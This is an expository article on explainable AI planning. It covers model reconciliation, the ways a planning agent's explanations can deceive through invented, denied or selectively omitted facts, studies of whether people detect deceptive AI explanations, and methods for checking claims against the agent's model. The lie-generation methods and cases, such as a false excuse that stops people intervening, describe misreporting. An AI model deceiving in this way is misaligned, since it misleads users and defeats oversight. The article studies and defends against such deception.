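# Checking a planning agent's explanations against ground truth

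## What does a planning agent claim when it explains a plan?

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner takes a description of a task and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to a goal. A planning agent is a robot or software program that acts on the plans its planner finds. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, lists energy grids, warehouses, air traffic control and search and rescue among the fields that now use automated planning.

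People who work with a planning agent often expect a different plan from the one it produces. Sometimes they have miscalculated, but often they have reasoned correctly from different beliefs about the task. They may think a shut door is open, or not know that the robot has to fold its arm before it drives. The agent can then explain its plan by telling them what they got wrong or didn't know. Such an explanation can convince people even if it is false, or true but selective, so it matters whether anyone can check it. Checking it requires a precise account of what the agent has claimed, which starts from how planners describe a task.

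### Tasks, actions and plans

Most of these descriptions descend from STRIPS, a problem solver for robots that Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, presented while they were still building it at the Stanford Research Institute. In the modern form that Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, use, a task has five parts, M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩:

- F is a set of facts, each of which can be true or false. A state is the set of facts that are true at some moment, and any fact missing from the set counts as false.
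- A is a set of actions. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), which must hold before it can run, add effects add(a), which it makes true, and delete effects del(a), which it makes false.
- I is the starting state.
- G is the goal, a list of facts that must hold at the end. Facts outside the list may turn out either way.
- C gives each action a cost greater than zero.

An action a can run in a state s only if pre(a) ⊆ s, and it leads to the state (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a). Any fact the action does not add or delete stays the same. Nilsson and Fikes adopted that convention because an earlier system had needed a separate axiom for everything an action does not change, such as the fact that boxes stay put when the robot moves.

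The usual language for writing all this down is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, drew up for a planning competition. A robot's move from one room to another might look like this:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to - room ?w - way)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?from)
                     (joins ?w ?from ?to)
                     (clear ?w))
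  :effect (and (robot-at ?to)
               (not (robot-at ?from))))
```

The names with question marks are variables, so this one definition covers every pair of rooms. The robot must be in the room it leaves, a door or passage must join the two rooms, and that door or passage must be clear. Afterwards the robot is in the new room and no longer in the old one. The second change is a delete effect, which is written with "not" in PDDL. A PDDL task consists of a domain, which contains the facts and actions, and a problem, which contains the starting state and goal. Together they make up the domain model.

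A plan is valid in a domain model if every action's preconditions hold when the action is executed and the goal holds at the end. It is optimal if no other valid plan has a lower cost. Both properties depend on the model as well as the plan, so the same sequence of actions can be optimal in one model, valid but not optimal in another, and impossible in a third.

Ghallab and colleagues meant PDDL to express the "physics" of a domain and to contain no advice about how to search for a plan. This makes checking easier, because a person or a second program can work out what follows from the domain model without knowing how the planner operates. However, a PDDL file does not record what else influenced the planner's choice.

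### A robot, a pool and some rubble

Suppose a robot stands in the engine room E of a damaged building and must reach the pool P. A user outside follows its progress on a map. Door d leads from E to a corridor C, and two passages, p1 and p2, lead from C to P. Another route goes through the pump room U and the fan room F. Every move costs 1.

| Way | Joins | User's model (M_U) | Agent's model (M_A) |
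|---|---|---|---|
| d | E and C | clear | clear |
| p1 | C and P | clear | blocked |
| p2 | C and P | clear | blocked |
| w1 | E and U | clear | clear |
| w2 | U and F | clear | clear |
| w3 | F and P | clear | clear |

M_A is the domain model the agent plans with, and M_U is what the user believes about the same task. The user expects the robot to go E-C-P, which takes two moves. But rubble has blocked both passages on that route, so the robot goes E-U-F-P, which takes three. The two models agree about everything else, including the move action.

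Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) use a similar scene in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. A search robot and its commander start with the same blueprint, but their models come to differ as the robot finds collapsed walls and debris that the commander cannot see.

### Explaining by correcting the user's model

Planners could produce explanations long before 2017, but mostly in terms of their own models, as if the listener shared them. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, called this a soliloquy and proposed model reconciliation instead. The method takes the agent's model M_A, the user's model M_U, and a plan π that is optimal in M_A. It outputs a model update, which is a set of items to add to the user's model (E+) and items to remove from it (E−). An item can be a fact in the starting state, a goal,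 a precondition, an effect or a cost.

Write M_U′ for the user's model after the update, cost(π, M) for the cost of π in a model M, counted as infinite if π is not valid there, and best(M) for the cost of an optimal plan in M. A complete explanation then satisfies three conditions:

1. cost(π, M_A) = best(M_A), so the plan is optimal for the agent.
2. cost(π, M_U′) = best(M_U′), so the plan is also optimal for the corrected user.
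3. Every item in E+ is in M_A, and no item in E− is.

The user questions a plan by offering a foil, an alternative plan in the form "why not do this instead?" An explanation that meets the second condition answers every foil at once, because no plan the user can construct from the corrected model is better than π. Ties are still possible, so a user who finds another three-move route can reasonably ask why the robot preferred its own, and the explanation does not answer that question.

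In the building, the robot tells the user that p1 and p2 are blocked. Formally, E+ is empty and E− contains "the start has clear p1" and "the start has clear p2". Both corrections are needed, because with only one the user would still send the robot through the other passage, which also takes two moves. With both, the corridor is a dead end and the shortest plan takes three moves.

Chakraborti and colleagues find such updates by searching through models much as a planner searches through states. The search starts at M_U, makes one correction at a time toward M_A, and solves the planning task again in each model it reaches. It stops at the first model in which π is optimal. In the building example, it tries no corrections, then p1 alone, then p2 alone, then both. On four problems from BlocksWorld, a standard block-stacking test domain, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models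 differed in three places, and between 48 seconds and nearly two hours when they differed in ten.

### How much to tell

An agent could avoid the search by reporting every difference between the models. That explanation would be complete but, in a realistic task, far too long to read. The agent could instead report only the differences that concern actions in its plan. In the building example, it would then report nothing, because the user already understands the three moves of the detour correctly and is mistaken about a route the robot did not take.

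Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define the minimally complete explanation, the smallest update that makes the plan optimal in the user's model. The two corrections about p1 and p2 are an example. To measure how much such explanations omit, the researchers made artificial "user" models by deleting preconditions and effects at random from three test domains. In BlocksWorld and in Rover, a domain about planetary exploration, each pair of models differed in ten places, and the minimal explanations contained one to three corrections. In Logistics, a transport domain with five differences, they contained four or five. Minimal explanations can therefore omit most of the differences, but how many they omit depends heavily on the task.

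A later correction, even a true one, can invalidate a minimal explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues show this with Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The user knows none of this and wonders why the robot tucks its arm before carrying a block to another room. Telling the user that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain the plan. But if the user later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan stops making sense again, because the user still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso and thinks the robot skipped a step.

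A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest complete explanation that no further true correction can overturn. For Fetch, it takes two corrections, such as that tucking lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso. The user still does not know that moving requires a tucked arm, but learning this would not overturn the explanation. Correcting the user about the tucked arm requirement and the fact that tucking lowers the torso would work equally well.

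The two corrections cover every difference between the models of the building as described, so the distinction doesn't matter there. Adding a storeroom S between E and P makes it matter. The user thinks the way from E to S is shut and the way from S to P is clear, and both beliefs are wrong. The corrections about p1 and p2 still suffice, because the user sees no way into the storeroom. Once the user learns that the robot can get from E to S, the user's map shows a two-move route E-S-P, and the detour looks foolish. A monotonic explanation would have included a third correction, that the way from S to P is blocked.

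A plan may have more than one minimal explanation, so the agent or its designer may be able to choose what to mention. But Sreedharan and colleagues report that people sometimes interpret formally equivalent explanations differently and prefer corrections about what actions do.

### What the method takes for granted

M_U is the agent's estimate of what the user believes. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that "there is, of course, no PDDL inside the human's head". If the estimate is wrong, the agent may correct a mistake the user never made and miss one they did make. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) makes this a main criticism, arguing that it is unrealistic to expect someone who depends on an assistive robot to spell out everything they believe. The user can at least notice this kind of error and say, for example,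 that they never thought p1 was clear.

The basic method also assumes that the user can plan as well as the agent. This is harmless in a building with six routes through it, but in a task with thousands of actions, a user whose model has been fully corrected may still be unable to tell whether a better plan exists, and has to trust the agent. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest assuming only that the user's plans come within some margin of the optimum, which makes the mathematics more realistic but does not help that user verify anything. Despite these objections, the formulation is still in use. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review, describes explanation as bringing the human's model closer to the robot's by minimal changes.

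### Six claims in one explanation

When an agent gives "passages p1 and p2 are blocked" as the reason for its plan, it claims much more than that two passages are blocked. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) makes a related point about users' questions. Answering "Why didn't you do something else?" requires comparing plans, while answering "Why do I need to replan?" requires identifying the condition that the plan relied on and that has turned out to be false. A single answer can likewise contain claims that need quite different evidence.

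| Claim | In the building | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The plan works | E-U-F-P is valid in M_A | Stepping through the plan in M_A, as a plan validator does |
| The corrections are true of M_A | M_A lists neither p1 nor p2 as clear | Looking up the two entries |
| No better plan exists | No valid plan in M_A costs less than 3 | An argument that covers every cheaper plan |
| The agent left out nothing that matters | No unmentioned difference would change the user's verdict | Both complete models, and a standard for what matters |
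| M_A matches the world | Rubble really does fill both passages | Observation of the building |
| The agent used M_A | The robot took the detour because its planner found it in M_A | Evidence of how the agent reached its decision |

Each claim needs its own test, because an explanation can pass several tests and fail another. A faulty planner might return E-U-P, which goes through a wall, even though everything the robot said about the rubble was true. The robot might also give a false reason for a sound plan by blaming door d.

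A user can easily misjudge whether a plan is optimal, because they can compare it only with the alternatives on their own map. Suppose M_A contains a hatch from the pump room directly to the pool. The user's map does not show it, and the planner, which stops at the first valid plan it finds, has missed it. The detour works, and both corrections to the user's map are true. The user finds nothing shorter than three moves on the corrected map and is satisfied, but the robot could have gone E-U-P in two. Model reconciliation excludes this case by requiring at the outset that π be optimal in M_A, but a user who receives only the corrections cannot confirm that π meets this requirement. Whether a plan is optimal also depends on what is being measured. Fox and colleagues point out that one plan may take longer and cost less than another, so an agent that minimises moves has shown nothing about time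 or danger.

The claim that nothing important is missing is less definite than the claims around it in the table. Monotonicity gives it one exact meaning, which is that no further true correction would make the plan look worse than some alternative. That covers the storeroom and the hatch, but not everything a user might care about. If M_A records that passing through the fan room switches off the ventilation, and the robot's goal concerns only the pool, the ventilation doesn't affect which plan is optimal. Even a minimally monotonic explanation will then omit this effect, though someone working in the building might well think it the most important fact in the model.

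Even if all of this is in order, the robot could still be wrong about the building. Sreedharan and colleagues state that the agent's model need not be the ground truth, and that the agent can explain only in terms of what it takes to be true. If a crew cleared p1 an hour ago and the robot's map is out of date, its explanation is faithful to M_A but false of the world. Nilsson and Fikes drew the underlying distinction in 1970, when they warned readers not to confuse an operator, which is the description of an action that the planner manipulates, with the routine that moves the robot. For most purposes, M_A is the right thing to check an explanation against, because the comparison shows whether the agent has been candid, but it cannot show whether the agent is correct.

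Even if M_A is accurate, it may have played no part in the decision. Suppose an engineer has given the robot a standing instruction to keep out of corridor C, stored outside the domain model. The robot would have gone round by the pump room whether or not there was rubble in the passages. When the user asks why, a separate program compares M_A with the user's map and reports that p1 and p2 are blocked. The plan is valid and optimal, the corrections are true, and the models now agree, but the rubble is not why the robot took the detour. The instruction does not appear in a PDDL file, because PDDL excludes such advice by design. Only evidence from outside the file, such as what the robot does after someone clears a passage, could reveal it.

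## How can an explanation mislead, and do people notice?

Model reconciliation keeps the agent honest by requiring every correction to agree with M_A. When Chakraborti and colleagues proposed the method, they noted that a planner without this requirement could give "alternative explanations" that are false according to M_A. *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) drops the requirement, so the same search no longer has to move toward M_A. The user still ends up unable to think of a better plan, just as with a true explanation.

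An agent can also drop the requirement that its plan be optimal in M_A. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this the persuasion process and define it without M_A. Given the user's model and any plan, the agent looks for a model in which that plan is optimal.

### Denying and inventing

In a lie of omission, as Chakraborti and Kambhampati use the term, the agent denies something that M_A contains, for example by saying "there is no door d". The name is a little misleading, because the agent makes a false statement rather than just keeping quiet. To find such lies, the agent can search toward an empty model instead of M_A, so that every step deletes something from the user's model. A deletion is a lie if M_A contains the deleted item; otherwise it is an honest correction, like removing "p1 is clear".

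In a lie of commission, the agent invents something that M_A does not contain. The search now has no fixed target and can end at any model built from items in M_A and M_U. To invent something that appears in neither, the agent needs another source. Chakraborti and Kambhampati suggest borrowing from story-writing software, which uses a database of related words to generate plausible new actions. In their illustration, the robot claims to have seen a Wumpus, a monster from an old computer game.

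The same false statement can be a lie of omission or a lie of commission, depending on how engineers wrote the model. Suppose the robot falsely reports that door d is blocked. In the building's domain model, a usable door has a "clear" fact, so the robot removes "clear d" and the lie is one of omission. If the engineers had listed blocked doors instead, the robot would add "blocked d" and the lie would be one of commission. A checker that looked only for invented facts would catch only the second lie.

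### Why a lie can be shorter than the truth

In the building, the true explanation needs two corrections, one for each blocked passage. The false explanation "Door d does not exist" needs only one, because both short routes go through that door. It would still need only one if ten blocked passages led from the corridor to the pool, but the true explanation would then need ten. A true explanation has to rule out each rival route by citing what really blocks it, while a false one can deny something that all the rival routes share.

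Chakraborti and Kambhampati nevertheless argue that lying is computationally harder. An honest search covers only combinations of real differences between the models, at most 2^|M_A Δ M_U| of them, where M_A Δ M_U is the set of items that appear in one model but not the other. For lies of commission, the bound rises to 2^(|M_A|+|M_U|). In the building example, the models differ in two items, so an honest search covers four models. If the robot may lie about which of the six ways are clear, the search covers 64.

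Allowing lies enlarges the search space but can still shorten the search, because a search that tries small updates first can stop as soon as it finds a lie that works. With ten blocked passages, an honest search in this order would try all 1,024 combinations of true corrections to find the one that explains the plan. A search that could falsely mark any single door or passage as blocked would succeed within 15 tries, so the difficulty of lying is not much of a safeguard.

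The agent might lie to help the user. For example, a rescue robot with little bandwidth, talking to someone with little time, may give a false explanation because it is shorter than the true one. But a user who believes there is no door will not think of the corridor, and so will not send a crew to clear the rubble. Sreedharan and colleagues add that the agent may be mistaken, perhaps because of a faulty sensor, and that people may judge it more harshly for a lie that goes wrong than for an honest error.

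### Three misleading explanations

In three variations on the building, the explanation goes wrong in a different way each time. In all three variations, the robot takes the route E-U-F-P and the user ends up satisfied.

| Case | What the robot tells the user | What M_A contains | Is the plan optimal in M_A? | Are the updates true of M_A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Door d does not exist | Door d exists and is clear | Yes | No |
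| Selective | p1 and p2 are blocked | A collapsed wall has opened a way from U to P | No | Yes |
| Silent side effect | p1 and p2 are blocked | Entering F sets off an alarm | Yes | Yes |

In the false case, the robot has chosen the best plan and lied only about the reason.

In the selective case, everything the robot says is true, but its plan is poor. The robot knows that the collapsed wall allows the two-move route E-U-P and does not mention it. Perhaps its operator wants it to inspect the fan room and would rather not say so. To the user, this looks the same as the case of the hatch between the pump room and the pool, which was also missing from the map, although in that case the planner had overlooked the shorter route rather than hidden it.

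Leaving out the silent side effect breaks none of the rules of model reconciliation. Like the ventilation in the fan room, the alarm does not affect which plan is optimal, so even a minimally monotonic explanation omits it. With both passages blocked, every route to the pool goes through F, but a user who knew about the alarm might have preferred to leave the robot where it was.

### Do minimal explanations already mislead?

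Chakraborti and Kambhampati acknowledge that ordinary model reconciliation is also somewhat deceptive. To keep its explanation minimal, the agent leaves in place misconceptions it knows about, and the user may rely on them in later decisions. In one variant, the agent questions the user to find out what they don't know and uses the gaps to shorten its explanation. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this worrisome on its face but legitimate. They also observe that this kind of deception results from trying to be brief, whereas someone would have to program the other kinds deliberately.

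The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) warns about systems that learn which information to give without an explicit model of the user. These systems may end up giving whatever explanations users find satisfying, whether or not they are true.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati defend minimal explanations on the grounds that people also explain selectively. Someone explaining why they were late doesn't usually list every cause, and social scientists consider this selectivity normal. An experiment from the same research group supports this only in part, because participants were mostly selective only when asked to be. Chakraborti and colleagues asked 22 people to explain twelve plans to a teammate with an outdated map by marking corrections on the map. The 12 people who only had to show that each plan was correct and optimal mostly marked every difference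 between the maps. The 10 who also had to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimal explanations. The maps had few differences and there was no time limit, so a full explanation took little effort, and people might be more selective in a real emergency.

What people usually leave out of explanations doesn't determine which omissions are acceptable. If the robot doesn't mention that the way from the storeroom to the pool is blocked, the worst result is that the user later objects to a plan that was the best one. But leaving out the collapsed wall prevents a valid objection. The second omission is clearly worse, though both explanations contain only true statements.

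Medicine suggests a stricter standard, which requires disclosing some facts even if they would not change the decision. In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite the 2004 case Chester v Afshar, in which a surgeon did not mention a 1–2% risk of paralysis. The court found against the surgeon without requiring the patient to prove they would have refused the operation. By that standard, the robot should mention the alarm.

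### Would people accept a white lie?

In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) asked 147 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, about a version of the false case. The participants imagined a search of a building after an earthquake, in which one teammate asks why the other is taking such a winding route. The true answer is that rubble blocks the direct way in several places, but it would be quicker to say, falsely, that a single door is blocked. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether giving the false answer was acceptable. One group of 49 imagined telling the lie to a human teammate, a second group of 50 judged a robot that told it to a human, and a third group of 48 imagined telling it to a robot.

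Respondents leaned toward approving of the lie, most strongly among those who would be lying to a robot, about 60% of whom were positive. When asked whether the lie would still be fine if the teammate was likely to find out, only those with a robot teammate still leaned positive. Sreedharan and colleagues later took the survey as a sign that lay users are open to agents that deceive for the good of the team. That reading is generous, because the firmest support was for people lying to robots, approval that depends on not getting caught is a weak form of consent, and no respondent was the target of the lie.

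Participants were more comfortable with an explanation that was true but had played no part in the decision. For example, the teammate could say that the left and right halves of the building do not connect in the upper part of the map, although the plan had not come from reasoning at that level. Of those with a human teammate, 15% objected and more than half approved. Support was about ten points higher when a robot gave the explanation to a human. Many people seem not to mind if an explanation does not describe how the agent reached its decision, as long as it is accurate.

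### Do people notice?

People can reason well from explanations that correct their map. In a second experiment by Chakraborti and colleagues, 27 people played the commander of a search robot and judged whether its plans on twelve maps were optimal or merely workable. They could give up a few points to see an explanation. Those who saw one usually judged correctly, and could usually tell when it was not enough to prove a plan optimal. But every explanation was true. None of the plans was impossible to carry out either, although the researchers had warned of a heavy penalty for accepting such a plan.

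The result is therefore not evidence that people can spot a lie, and the skill it measured may not help them do so. In this framework, a false explanation makes the plan optimal on the user's map once they have updated it to match. A user who reasons perfectly from that map will conclude that the plan is optimal, and may be easier to mislead than someone whose poor reasoning leaves them suspicious. About 40% of the time, participants also asked for no explanation of a plan that was not optimal on their own map.

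A false explanation can keep people from intervening when they otherwise would. *Mental Model-based Generation of Lies for Insider Threat Modeling* (Cates and Sreedharan, 2026) reports that 16 of 21 people stopped a misbehaving robot that gave no excuse, but only 1 of 21 did so when it gave a false one.

Studies of language models have larger samples, though their tasks are further from planning. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people rate the truth of statements from 1 to 5, before and after feedback from an AI system. Their analysis of news headlines covers 11,780 observations. When the system wrongly labelled a false headline as true, belief in it rose by 0.71 points, and an explanation written by GPT-3 added another 0.32. Wrongly labelling a true headline as false lowered belief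 by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. Deceptive explanations also changed beliefs more than honest ones did, perhaps partly because people who already lean toward the truth have less room to move in that direction.

Danry and colleagues found that participants gave less credence to deceptive explanations that were logically invalid, meaning that the stated reasons did not support the conclusion. But a planner's false explanation can still be valid. The detour would be the shortest route if there were no door d, so the only flaw is the false premise that the door doesn't exist. The user therefore needs some way to check that premise against M_A.

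Selective explanations may be even harder to catch. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people an AI system's step-by-step reasoning about a moral situation, which was presented as a picture with a short text. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and planted a single kind of error in the rest. Each participant saw one example and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

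| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Participants who missed an error trusted the system about as much as those who had seen flawless reasoning. Across all the examples, confident wording lowered the share of participants who reported an error to 40.5%, from 50.4% with hedged wording. The comparison with planning is imperfect, because a missing step in an argument differs from a missing wall on a map, and some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. But these participants could see the picture and text, whereas the robot's user cannot see the building and so has even less chance of noticing what the robot left out.

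Other AI systems also miss these errors. Park and colleagues gave the same task to six models that can read both images and text, and the models caught 30–68% of omissions and 70–94% of contradictions. Omission detection rose from 31% with a general prompt to 79% with one that described the types of error, without more false alarms. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90%, but it also produced false alarms on half of the examples that had no errors.

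People can struggle to identify a deceptive agent even when they know one is present. In the game *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), players questioned two language-model agents about an invented incident, knowing that exactly one had permission to deceive. They identified it in 56.6% of 415 completed sessions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A simple rule based on the agents' wording was right 75.6% of the time, because the deceptive agent tended to give shorter, vaguer and less helpful answers. A planner that fills in a fixed sentence such as "way __ is blocked" would not give that clue, since its true and false reports would have the same style.

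Another possible remedy is to show people the case against an answer as well as the case for it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with difficult science and mathematics problems and an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 58.0% when they saw an argument in favour, and 46.9% when they saw arguments on both sides. Each condition had only 25 people and about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of this size could be due to chance. A robot that is hiding the collapsed wall could also list harmless drawbacks of its route without mentioning the wall, so the case against would have to come from someone else with access to M_A.

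## Can a claimed correction be checked against the agent's domain model?

The robot's statement that door d does not exist contradicts M_A, so anyone who can read M_A can catch the lie. A person could check this by eye for a small building, but a realistic task requires a program, with the model and the explanation in a form it can compare.

### Turning a model into a list

Sreedharan and colleagues break a domain model down into separate entries, each of which records one thing the model contains. The usual name for these entries is model parameters, and Γ(M) stands for the set of all the parameters of a model M. There are six kinds:

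- the start has fact f
- the goal has fact f
- action a has precondition f
- action a has add effect f
- action a has delete effect f
- action a has cost c

The parameters of a model with n facts and m actions are a subset of 2n + 3mn possible parameters, not counting costs. Each subset describes exactly one model, so two models written with the same facts and actions are identical if and only if they have the same parameters.

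In the building example, suppose M_A records each way only in the direction toward the pool. The start then has 11 facts: the robot is at E, six ways join their rooms, and four of the ways are clear. The goal adds one parameter. The move action adds six: three preconditions, an add effect, a delete effect and a cost. Γ(M_A) therefore has 18 members, and Γ(M_U) has 20, because the user also believes that p1 and p2 are clear.

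### The truth test

A model update turns Γ(M_U) into (Γ(M_U) − E−) ∪ E+. Model reconciliation already requires M_A to contain every item in E+ and none in E−. In terms of parameters, the update is true of M_A exactly when

E+ ⊆ Γ(M_A) and E− ∩ Γ(M_A) = ∅.

Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) state the condition in this form in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*. A checker can apply it from the outside with one lookup per item.

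| What the robot says | Update | What the lookup finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 and p2 are blocked | E−: the start has "clear p1"; the start has "clear p2" | Neither is in Γ(M_A) | Pass |
| Door d does not exist | E−: the start has "d joins E and C" | It is in Γ(M_A) | Fail |
| Door d needs a key | E+: moving from E to C through d has the precondition "robot has key" | It is not in Γ(M_A) | Fail |

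The third claim concerns only one door, so the checker has to look at one particular move rather than the general definition of moving. M_A contains no facts about keys, so the robot has misreported its own model. The real door might still need a key, but the robot did not plan with that information.

The test does not use M_U, so it works even if the agent has misjudged what the user believes. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati, 2022) uses a stricter definition, which also requires every correction to change something in the user's model. An agent that tells users what they already know breaks that rule but is not lying.

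One weakness of this check is that an ordinary PDDL model treats any fact missing from a state as false. M_A may lack "clear p1" because the robot saw rubble there or because it never looked, and the statement "p1 is blocked" passes in both cases. A pass therefore means only that the agent plans as if p1 were blocked. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) uses a logic that separates what is true from what the agent knows. This logic distinguishes "the robot knows p1 is blocked" from "the robot does not know that p1 is clear", which an ordinary PDDL model cannot do.

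### General claims need inference

Suppose the robot says, "There is no way through on the left," meaning by way of the corridor. No entry in Γ(M_A) states this, so the checker has to derive it:

1. A move requires the door or passage to be clear.
2. The only ways onward from the corridor are p1 and p2.
3. Neither is clear at the start.
4. No action in M_A makes a way clear, so neither ever will be.

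The fourth step is easy to forget. If M_A included an action for shovelling rubble, "p1 and p2 are blocked" would still pass the truth test, because both are blocked at the start. But the general claim would be false, since the robot could dig through. Belle's logic has separate notation for a statement that is true now and one that stays true after any sequence of actions. The claim about the left side is the second kind, and it is true of M_A only if it follows logically from the whole model.

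A claim that no route goes through the corridor can be easier to refute than to confirm. A single route through it refutes the claim, and anyone can check that route step by step in M_A. Confirming the claim in a large task requires proving that no such route exists, which is much more work than a lookup.

### The same model in different words

Lookup also requires the explanation and the checker's copy of M_A to use the same vocabulary. Engineers often rewrite domain models to make planners run faster, so the copy may look different from the file on the robot even though both describe the same actions. The checker then has to determine whether the differences change what the actions do.

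*D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) presents a program of the same name that compares two PDDL domains. It defines a domain's reach set as all pairs of states (s, s′) such that some legal sequence of actions leads from s to s′. Two domains are functionally equivalent if some one-to-one renaming of their predicates gives them equal reach sets for every set of objects. Predicates are the templates, such as "clear", from which facts are made.

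D-VAL first uses a planner to find and remove macros, which are actions that a sequence of other actions can replace. It then uses a constraint solver to look for a consistent matching between the predicates of the two domains. One example was Mystery, a transport domain whose designers had renamed "load" to "overcome", "unload" to "succumb" and "move" to "feast" to disguise it. After the researchers adjusted both files to fit the program's input rules, D-VAL recovered the matching and proved the domains equivalent.

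Shrinah and colleagues ran 75 tests on altered versions of 13 competition domains. D-VAL took less than 43 seconds for each and never gave a wrong verdict, but it sometimes gave none because it cannot disprove equivalence when a domain has several actions with the same kind of effect, such as a lift's "up" and "down".

A proof of functional equivalence guarantees that two domains can solve the same problems, but not that they do so with the same plans or equally efficient ones. In one test, the researchers deleted an action from a hiking domain, expecting to break the equivalence, but D-VAL correctly found the domains still equivalent because a sequence of three other actions had the same effect. A journey that took one step in the original domain now took three, so a plan that is optimal in one domain may not be optimal in an equivalent one.

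D-VAL also ignores the starting state and the goal. It would report M_A and M_U as equivalent because they differ only in their starting states. It can show that two files describe the same kind of robot, but it can't check a claim about where the rubble is.

*Theory Alignment via a Classical Encoding of Regular Bisimulation* (Coulter, Ilie and colleagues, 2022) offers a stricter comparison that does cover the starting state. The two models must have the same objects and action names but can describe facts differently. The method merges them into one planning task in which every action changes both models at once. It also adds "failure actions", which can run only when one model allows an action and the other forbids it. A planner then searches for a way to reach a failure action. If there is none, the two models allow exactly the same sequences of actions.

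For M_A and M_U, the planner would quickly find a mismatch: after the robot enters the corridor, the user's model allows a move through p1 that the agent's model does not. The planner returns each mismatch as a sequence of actions that a person can follow, but it returns only one at a time. As published, the method does not compare goals or costs. If those also match and the planner proves that no failure action is reachable, the checker can safely use one model in place of the other, even to test whether a plan is optimal.

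### Translating ordinary language

Robots usually explain themselves in sentences, and someone has to translate each sentence into model parameters before a program can test it. A mistake in the translation can reverse the result. "Passage p1 is blocked" should be translated as removing the fact "clear p1". If the translator instead adds a new fact, "blocked p1", the lookup fails because M_A has no such fact, and the robot appears to be lying when it is being honest.

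Vague wording can let a misleading claim pass the check. "Door d is out of use" might mean that nobody can get through the door, which is false of M_A, or that the robot's plan does not use it, which is true. A checker who lets the agent choose the translation may test the true reading while the user believes the false one.

Coulter and colleagues provide some evidence that such errors are hard to spot, although their subjects wrote whole models rather than single claims. They gave 86 groups of one to three students a written description of a dungeon with locked corridors and coloured keys, and asked them to model it in PDDL. Some submissions contained subtle errors that only comparison with a reference model revealed. The researchers give the example of a light-switch model in which turning on a light does not delete the fact that it is off. A planner still finds the right plan for the exercise,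 so running the model does not reveal the error.

The simplest precaution is for the agent to send the formal update and let a separate program produce the sentence from a fixed template. An engineer can then check each template once. For free text, two people can translate the same claim independently, and any disagreement will at least reveal an ambiguity. It also helps to translate the parameters back into plain words and ask the user "Is this what you understood?", because the check is meant to test the claim as the user understood it.

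### What the truth test lets through

The truth test checks only the items in the update, so it cannot catch an omission. It therefore passes the two true corrections about p1 and p2 in both the selective case, where the robot hides the collapsed wall, and the silent side effect case, where the robot does not mention the alarm.

One remedy is to list the full difference between the models, Γ(M_A) Δ Γ(M_U), which researchers call a model patch explanation. In the selective case it has four items:

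- Only M_U has "clear p1".
- Only M_U has "clear p2".
- Only M_A has "the gap joins U and P".
- Only M_A has "clear gap".

A user who reads the last two will see the route E-U-P and ask why the robot did not take it. In the silent case, the list includes the fact that moving into F switches on an alarm, unless the user already knew this.

That condition makes the list less reliable. If the agent wrongly assumes that the user has heard about the collapsed wall, the wall is not in the difference between M_A and the agent's version of M_U. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) notes that users may revise their beliefs without the robot's knowledge, and proposes that the user and robot work out the differences through dialogue. A checker can also ask users to write down their own map and compare it with M_A.

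The other remedy is to test the plan against properties the user cares about. The checker steps through E-U-F-P in M_A, records which facts change, and compares them with a list of facts that should not change. If "alarm off" is on that list, the plan fails the test at its second move. This test works without M_U and also helps users who know about the alarm but have not noticed that the plan will set it off.

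*Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between preserving facts, policies and goals when a planner tries to avoid side effects. A checker could use the same division to test whether the alarm stays off, whether a second robot's usual way of working would still succeed after the plan, and whether a repair crew could still reach its goal.

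Property tests cover only what someone has thought to ask about and what M_A represents. If M_A has no facts about alarms, the plan will pass. The tests are also a poor defence against the selective case, because stepping through the robot's own plan cannot establish that no lower-cost plan exists. The full difference is therefore the better safeguard against hidden alternatives, while property tests are better for hidden consequences.

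### The price of a complete list

Listing every difference is easy, but Sreedharan and colleagues proved in their 2022 paper on complexity that finding a short explanation is harder. The table compares the worst-case complexity of several tasks for models in which every action has a cost of 1.

| Task | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| Test whether the corrections are true of M_A | One lookup per correction |
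| List the full difference | Proportional to the size of the models |
| Confirm that a given plan is optimal in a given model | coNP-complete |
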